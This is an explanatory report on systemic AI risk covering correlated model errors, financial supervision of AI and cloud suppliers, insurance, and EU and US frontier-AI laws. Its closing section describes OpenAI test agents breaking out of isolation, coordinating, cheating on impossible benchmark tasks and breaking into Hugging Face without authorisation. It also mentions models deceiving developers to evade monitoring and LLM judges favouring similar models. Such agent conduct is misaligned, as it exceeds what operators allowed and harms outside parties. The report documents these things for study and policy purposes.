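### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

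Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model of two firms that hire from the same applicants.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. One applicant is outstanding, the rest are equally ordinary, and a coin toss decides which of two firms picks first. Each firm's own reviewer identifies the outstanding applicant half the time, independently of the other firm's reviewer. An algorithm that both firms can buy identifies her 70% of the time. A reviewer or algorithm that misses her ranks her last.

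If both firms use their own reviewers, one of them hires her 75% of the time, since she misses out only when both overlook her. If both use the algorithm, they make the same mistakes, and the figure drops to 70%. If only A uses the algorithm, A hires her 70% of the time when it picks first and 35% when it picks second, since B will already have taken her half the time, for an average of 52.5%. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her, with A's first.

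| | B uses its own reviewer | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own reviewer** | 37.5%, 37.5% | 32.5%, 52.5% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 52.5%, 32.5% | 35%, 35% |

A has a better chance with the algorithm whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy it, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have had if neither had bought it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises without either of them behaving recklessly.

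In this example, both firms would be better off with an algorithm that recognised the best applicant more than 75% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general assumptions, there is always some range of accuracy in which firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it. They do not show that any actual hiring or lending market is in that range. Applicants may also see this differently from the firms, because if a shared credit model misjudges someone, that person has no other bank to try.

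### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying from different AI companies protects against shared mistakes only if their models fail on different questions. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

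Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which is a problem for a bank that uses one model to check another.

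The earlier formula for two bonds defaulting together also gives how often both of such a bank's models are wrong on the same loan file. If each model is wrong on 10% of files and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of files, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. The second model therefore catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

These studies may overstate the problem. Some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers, and as models improve, these questions make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. If two good models give the same answer and the official one is faulty, they are counted as making the same mistake. The studies also tested older models than banks can buy now, and they used multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from credit decisions.

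Similar models may not behave alike in a market. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the European Central Bank simulated two types of investor. Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action pays best, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme episodes resembling bank runs. Large language models had such runs less often, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. If that holds outside the simulation, a market full of language models would be less prone to runs but harder for a supervisor to model.

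### What fund holdings can show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for signs of monoculture in real portfolios. They used the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with the American securities regulator, which gave them 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. Their theory combines four quantities in one measure:

r = φρβ / λ′

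Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their AI systems' signals, β is how strongly AI-driven prices feed back into what the systems are trying to predict, and λ′ is the effect of trading on prices. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). If β is zero, r is also zero, and similar signals make prices more volatile without magnifying a crash.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and conclude that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35. In that range, a market loss of $100 billion would grow to between $118 billion and $154 billion. These figures come from the model, and nobody has observed them in a crash.

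The most direct test compares the spread of returns within each group of managers in crises and in calm times. If AI users follow a common signal, the spread among them should be about the same in both. Among AI users, the spread was 8% wider in crises, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among the others, it was 41% wider. This fits the theory, but Meng and Chen acknowledge that quarterly data and the small number of crises limit the test's power. The failure to detect a change among AI users is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

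More seriously, the filings don't say who uses AI. Meng and Chen infer the 70% from a trend towards similar holdings, but portfolios can also become alike because more money follows the same share indexes. The filings also leave out most bets on falling prices and everything a fund buys and sells within a quarter, so they may not show a panic that lasts an afternoon. Meng and Chen write that AI makes markets less deep, but in their equations each trade moves prices less as AI spreads, which normally indicates a deeper market. The study gives a reason to collect better data on AI trading, but its range of 18 to 54% is too uncertain for setting capital requirements.

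### What worries the authorities

Financial authorities have warned about both forms of monoculture, and during 2026 their emphasis moved towards shared suppliers and cyberattacks. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches over financial stability. It ranks the features of AI that could make a crisis worse, putting the difficulty of monitoring first, followed by the small number of providers and then the similarity of models. AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors, and models that learn from past data may cope badly with unprecedented events.

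Cecchetti and colleagues suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, central bank lending and market rules, and making AI providers and users bear some of the risk. They say all these measures need further analysis, and warn that the uses of AI that attract attention may not be the most likely sources of a crisis.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) in August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. His most immediate concern was the effect of frontier models, the most capable of their time, on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of these models, and banks to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses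 'most immediate concern' to global financial system* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as urging firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also wanted banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines.

Powerful models may find software flaws quickly, so companies need to fix them quickly, but the FSB warned in June that rushed or badly executed patches could add to the problems. One example is CrowdStrike's update, a security measure that reached everyone before anybody had tried it on a few machines. Testing a patch first gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, and no rule gives the right delay for every patch.

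The foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks of AI. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), published with the review, covers banks and asset managers in more detail. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that financial firms could face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, and could also be harmed through borrowers whose businesses depend on AI. One of its main recommendations is better data, because existing surveys define AI differently and cover different groups of firms.

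### Circuit breakers

The Bank of England has raised the idea of market-wide circuit breakers for AI, and Cecchetti and colleagues want Europe to strengthen the ones it has. A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp fall, which gives people time to check whether the news justifies the price. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed how AI agents could change markets, payments and cyber risk. A pause in trading is more valuable when agents act faster than their owners can follow.

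Trading halts can backfire because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the circuit breaker.

A circuit breaker that halts only AI trading would need to identify AI orders. European trading venues already record which orders came from an algorithm, but those records don't show whether two algorithms rely on the same model. If AI systems were doing much of the buying, stopping them all would remove buyers as well as sellers. Halting the whole market avoids that problem, but it does nothing about an outage at a cloud provider.

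### Supervising the suppliers

Bank supervisors used to deal with technology companies only through the banks that hired them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, lets the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets oversee the most important suppliers directly. To identify these suppliers, the authorities look at how many large financial institutions depend on each one, what they depend on it for, and how hard it would be to replace.

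In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. They did not designate CrowdStrike, OpenAI or Anthropic, though many firms use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the designated cloud companies.

Overseers can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $300 billion a year, that is about $8 million a day. The recommendations are not binding, and a supplier can explain why it won't follow one. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service, but this threat is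 hard to believe if the banks have no other supplier to switch to.

British regulators have stronger formal powers but can use them only on companies designated by the Treasury, which was slow to designate any. According to Raconteur, the critical-third-party regime lets regulators directly oversee providers whose failure could affect several financial institutions. They can set rules for a designated company, give it directions and restrict the services it offers to the financial sector. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated none, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to start with major AI and cloud providers. The committee also asked for stress tests built around AI.

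Existing tests mainly assess whether each bank can recover on its own. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond to a successful attack on the databases of their core systems, and required 28 of them to carry out a recovery test. In 2026 it ordered euro-area banks to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. Neither exercise would necessarily show what happens when all the banks need the same supplier's engineers at once. A better test would ask every bank how it would respond to the same provider failing, then add up their planned actions, as the Bank of England did for a market shock in 2024.

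DORA also requires banks to have exit strategies for contracts that support critical functions, including a plan for moving the work to another supplier or in-house. These plans are useful when one bank has to leave a supplier after a dispute, but they can fail when many banks need to move at once. Suppose three cloud companies each serve a third of the market and each could take on 15% more work. If one fails, the other two can absorb only 30% of its customers' work, however good the customers' exit plans are. Supervisors could ask banks to pay for reserved capacity or to keep a simpler system that runs without AI. Either would cost money every year, so a bank that did neither would have lower costs than rivals that did.

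### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers began to withdraw from some AI risks in 2025. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion that would remove any claim connected with AI from the cover in several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point.

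Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Pooling risk fails here because the losses are correlated, and without past claims insurers can't estimate the correlation.

Insurers have only partly withdrawn from covering AI losses. Exclusions are often optional, some policies still cover AI losses without mentioning them, and specialist insurers have started to sell cover for AI systems that fail to perform. These specialists generally test a customer's system first and limit what they will pay. A hospital can probably insure against its own chatbot's mistakes, but cover is much harder to find for a mistake that every hospital's chatbot makes.

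The usual argument for a public backstop comes from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism, and lenders hesitated to finance large buildings without that cover. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Its current terms require insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large certified attack, each insurer pays the first part of its claims, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to an industry total of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million.

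A similar scheme for AI could keep cover available while insurers collect data. Insurers would still have a reason to inspect their customers because they would pay the first losses. But AI companies, unlike the policyholders in terrorism insurance, would help to cause the losses it covered. The American programme charges nothing in advance for the government's share and recovers some of the money later through surcharges. If AI developers got protection on those terms, they would have even less reason to prevent disasters whose damages exceed their assets.

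Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that governments should cover developers' largest losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, which experts would estimate in surveys. The fee would at least penalise carelessness, but it would rest on guesses, since the experts have no more past disasters to go on than insurers do. Government cover could also only pay for the damage, not get a payment system running again.

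### Are a few large providers safer?

The best argument against worrying about concentration is that big providers run systems better than banks do themselves. Amazon and Microsoft can afford security teams that a regional bank cannot, and they can move work between data centres when one fails. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* reports that industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover in July 2024, and concludes in favour of cloud systems. But systems that banks run themselves can also fail. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new platform built by its parent group, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, some for weeks.

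TSB's problems mostly affected TSB alone, but a fault in Amazon's largest cloud region, in Virginia, disrupted many companies on the same day, 20 October 2025. They included Lloyds Bank in Britain, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the payment app Venmo.

Suppose 100 banks run their own systems, and each is out of action on five days a year, independently of the rest. If they all move to one excellent provider, each is out of action on only one day a year, but all 100 fail on the same day. Bank-days lost fall from 500 to 100 a year. If the harm from an outage is proportional to the number of banks affected, the shared provider causes one-fifth as much harm as separate systems. If harm grows with the square of that number, because customers can no longer turn to another bank and payments between banks stop, the shared provider causes about eight times as much harm (10,000 units a year,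 compared with about 1,200 for separate systems).

Assuming that separate systems fail independently overstates their safety. Banks that ran everything themselves would still use many of the same operating systems and free software components. In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small program that records what other software does, exposed companies of every kind, whether they ran their own computers or used a provider's. Breaking up a large provider might therefore weaken banks' security without making their failures much more independent.

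Supervisors could collect much of the evidence needed to settle the argument. European financial firms have had to report major technology incidents under DORA since January 2025 and to keep registers of their suppliers. Supervisors could use these records to check whether firms that use large cloud providers have fewer or shorter outages than similar firms that don't. Payment data from days with major outages, such as 19 July 2024 and 20 October 2025, could show whether the harm grows faster than the number of firms affected. Drills in which several banks switch suppliers on the same day would show how much spare capacity exists. For AI, supervisors could give the main providers' models the same anonymised loan files and market news and count how often they make the same mistake. If the rate is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, requiring banks to use two AI companies would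 protect them from outages but much less from shared errors.

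## How European and American laws define large-scale AI risk

DORA applies to an AI company only when it supplies financial firms. Three other laws regulate the companies that train the most capable models, whoever their customers are: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need special rules. The American laws define large-scale risk as a sudden disaster, while the European definition can also cover slow and scattered harm. However, the AI Act relies heavily on developers to look for such harm.

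### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This differs from the term's meaning in finance. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

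The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a language model, engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations.

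A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users.

Developers of designated models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

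- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

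The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Other meanings of systemic AI risk

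Researchers use the term "systemic risk" more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Risto Uuk, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Daniel Guppy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and sorted the risks into 13 categories. These include security and loss of control, but also discrimination, environmental damage, concentrated power, harm to democracy and irreversible change.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts wrote for some 30 governments in January 2025, used yet another classification. It separated malicious use and malfunctions from systemic risks, in which it included lost jobs, market concentration and single points of failure. By that scheme, none of the four risks in the European code is systemic, because weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation are malicious uses and loss of control is a malfunction. The code's list does not include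 the risk of every bank depending on one AI provider.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

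The size of the harm is not enough by itself. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

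New York's RAISE Act originally used a different threshold from California's, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then rewrote the act, and the two states now share one definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). California had also considered 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft.

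Both laws apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments for the public and regularly send the state a summary of the dangers from models it uses internally.

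Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk. Since a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. The developer can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California's SB 53 imposes a narrower duty to report than the European code. Lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. If thieves copied a frontier model and hurt nobody, the developer would have five days to report it under the European code and no duty to report it under SB 53. Even without actual harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially raises catastrophic risk.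 Otherwise, SB 53 doesn't cover many of the near misses that make incident reporting useful in aviation.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | systemic risk | catastrophic risk | catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | no number | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Property damage | no number | over $1 billion | over $1 billion |
| Training compute | over 10²⁵ (presumption) | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |
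| Revenue for the full duties | none | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum European fine is €1.5 billion. A $1 million fine under the American laws would barely affect its finances, so those laws depend more on publicity and on the company's wish to stay on good terms with officials.

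### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and makes large developers pay for it. These developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement naming their owners and contacts for the office.

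The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. It moved the rules for hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and delayed those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

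These laws have little enforcement record to judge them by. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, keeps them confidential and does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties.

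### A sudden disaster

Suppose an AI agent working without supervision attacks a regional power grid in winter, and 80 people die. The American definition was written for this kind of event, a single incident in which a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and more than 50 people die. The AI Act also covers it, and the European code would require a report within two days because the attack disrupted critical infrastructure.

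Suppose an operator at a chemical plant asks an AI model which valve to open, an engineer approves the answer, and the resulting explosion kills 80 people. The explosion is a single incident and kills enough people to meet the threshold in California's SB 53. But the law would not count the risk of such an accident as catastrophic, however many people died, because the model neither helped with a weapon nor evaded control, and a human was supervising it.

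### A small error in thousands of deployments

Suppose 2,000 hospitals use dosing software built on the same model, and a flaw in the model causes one extra death every two years in each hospital. The flaw would cause 1,000 deaths a year across all the hospitals, but no single hospital would notice, because one extra death in two years would not stand out from its other deaths.

In California and New York, a catastrophic risk must involve a "single incident", and each death from the model's bad advice on doses is a separate incident, far below the threshold of 50 people. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident, since neither law defines the word. The deaths would still not qualify, because bad advice on doses is neither an attack nor an escape and so falls outside the conduct the laws list. The developer would therefore have no duty to report the deaths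 under either law.

European law handles this case better. The Act's definition mentions public health and harm that spreads through products built on a model, and the code requires a developer to report even one death if it learns that its model was involved. But the definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so if an older and simpler model would make the same dosing error, the developer can argue that the risk isn't systemic. The rules for medical devices would suit this case better, but the EU has postponed them to 2028.

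The same gap affects financial markets. If AI systems responding to similar signals all sold at once and reduced the total value of shares by $500 billion, the loss would not count toward the American thresholds, because both laws exclude lost share value from property damage.

American car safety law offers a way to close the gap. In the 1990s Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers in many crashes, and regulators eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress responded in 2000 with the TREAD Act, which requires carmakers to send the regulator regular counts of deaths, injuries and warranty claims for each model. Officials can then see patterns that no single crash reveals. An AI law could likewise add up the harm from the same AI model or the same fault over a year.

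### Gradual damage over ten years

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller disruptions from AI could weaken a society until a modest shock brings it down. She calls such risks accumulative and contrasts them with decisive events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. For example, suppose that over ten years most people come to get their news from a few AI models. Local newspapers close, voters lose the habit of checking what they read, and officials become easier to corrupt because nobody is watching them.

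The American laws do not cover the slow decline of the news. The decline has no specific date, no identifiable victims and no dollar figure for property damage. Even if someone could calculate the harm, it wouldn't arise from a single incident.

The European definition covers foreseeable harm to society as a whole, with no time limit, but the code covers less in practice. Its listed risk of manipulation involves strategically distorting what people believe or do, and nobody in this scenario is trying to mislead anyone. A developer would have to voluntarily identify the decline as a further systemic risk and show that it comes from the most advanced capabilities. Deadlines for reporting incidents don't help, because the damage doesn't happen on any particular day. The British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone loss over Halley Bay only because it had measured ozone there for decades, and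 no law requires a comparable record of AI's effect on public knowledge.

### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because in the past models trained with more compute were usually more capable. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

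In December 2026 Anthropic released evidence that the weakness was real. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, in reply to similar data from OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and reward, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Both American laws count this stage towards the threshold.

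The laws may still apply to Anthropic despite this finding. Kaplan wrote only of most models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks the largest ones probably used more compute. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply only to frontier models, so a smaller Claude model could be exempt even if it were among the most capable in the world. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with such models. Its whistleblower protection is broader, because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

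Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, the European figure.

A lower number would buy time, though perhaps not much. Suppose a dangerous capability takes C operations today, the legal threshold is T, and better methods divide the compute needed by g every year. Developers will be able to build the capability without crossing the threshold after

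ln(C / T) / ln(g) years

If C is 3 × 10²⁶ and g is 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ lasts one year and a threshold of 10²⁵ lasts about three. Dividing the threshold by ten makes it last about two years longer at that pace, and less if progress is faster. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and favour rich ones. He put the leading models at around 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The cost to small companies is a fair concern about a compute limit on its own, but less so where a law also has a revenue test, as California's does, because a small developer would then owe only the short report and incident notices. Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan's figures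 showed how far off outside estimates can be. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so a regulator that uses the number has to get it from the company.

### What happened to older technical limits

Legal definitions based on compute can become outdated, as the boiler specifications in American steamboat law did in the nineteenth century. After boiler explosions on steamboats, Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspections but left inspectors to decide what counted as safe. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and standards varied from port to port. In 1852 Congress instead wrote engineering details into the statute, including a list of permitted boiler materials and a pressure test. By 1871 boilers had changed, and Congress had to update the specifications. The 1871 law also created a national inspection service with the power to write its own rules.

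Over time, some American food safety rules have proved too weak and others too strict. From 1906, federal meat inspectors examined carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which can identify visibly sick animals but can't detect bacteria. In 1993, hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* killed four children in the western United States, and three years later the government made slaughterhouses test for bacteria. The Delaney clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose, became too strict. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the clause prohibited more residues that posed almost no danger, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticides.

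A compute limit could miss dangerous models while also covering ordinary ones. Developers can train a dangerous model with less compute as methods improve, and cheaper chips lead them to use more compute for ordinary models, which can then exceed the limit.

However, the vague steamboat law of 1838 worked worse than the detailed one of 1852, and the deadliest explosion, on the overcrowded *Sultana* in 1865, involved a badly repaired boiler that the existing rules should have kept out of service, so the steamboat laws don't show that fixed limits are useless. It is more useful to compare laws that officials can update with laws that only a legislature can. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and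 developers. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it has to consider whether outsiders could verify a new definition. Its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the "single incident" wording will stay unless lawmakers change it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California's choices will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

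### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora, Yejin Choi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI law should follow scientific evidence closely and that governments should help produce that evidence. They worry that rules written around imagined dangers may address the wrong risks, burden researchers who share their models freely, and protect the large companies that can afford to comply.

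Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof is itself a choice that favours industry. AI companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to study and publish. For decades, tobacco companies called for more research while their customers died.

For rare disasters, a simple calculation supports Casper and his colleagues. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, ten years will pass without one about 60% of the time. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was close to zero rather than 5%, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. However, the calculation doesn't support any particular rule, and a bad rule could do harm in each year that no catastrophe occurs.

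In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He asked a group of experts to work out what that meant. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) widened the meaning of evidence to include predictions, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with older technologies, as well as observed harm. Because the science of testing AI is immature, they recommended laws that generate evidence through published information, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm. They called compute thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised governments to be ready to replace compute as the measure, not just adjust the threshold.

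This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only deaths count as evidence, and SB 53 includes much of it. Casper and his colleagues also favour rules that produce information, so the two groups disagree less about the next step than their papers' titles suggest. But Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, and their principles do not specify how strong a prediction must be before a government restricts something profitable. In the 1970s, DuPont promised to act on credible evidence, but for more than a decade it judged the evidence insufficient.

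The laws also differ in what officials can do once they are convinced that a model is dangerous. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. California's officials can read an alarming report and pass it on, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop a release. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill that would let the government block some models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill uses California's figures of $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths or serious injuries.

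## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack caused no reported deaths and nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so it fell far short of a catastrophe as California and New York define it. OpenAI nevertheless called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

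### Cheating on an impossible test

An agent is a program that lets an AI model work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

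Outside groups METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the trouble to tasks that nobody could solve in the prescribed way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

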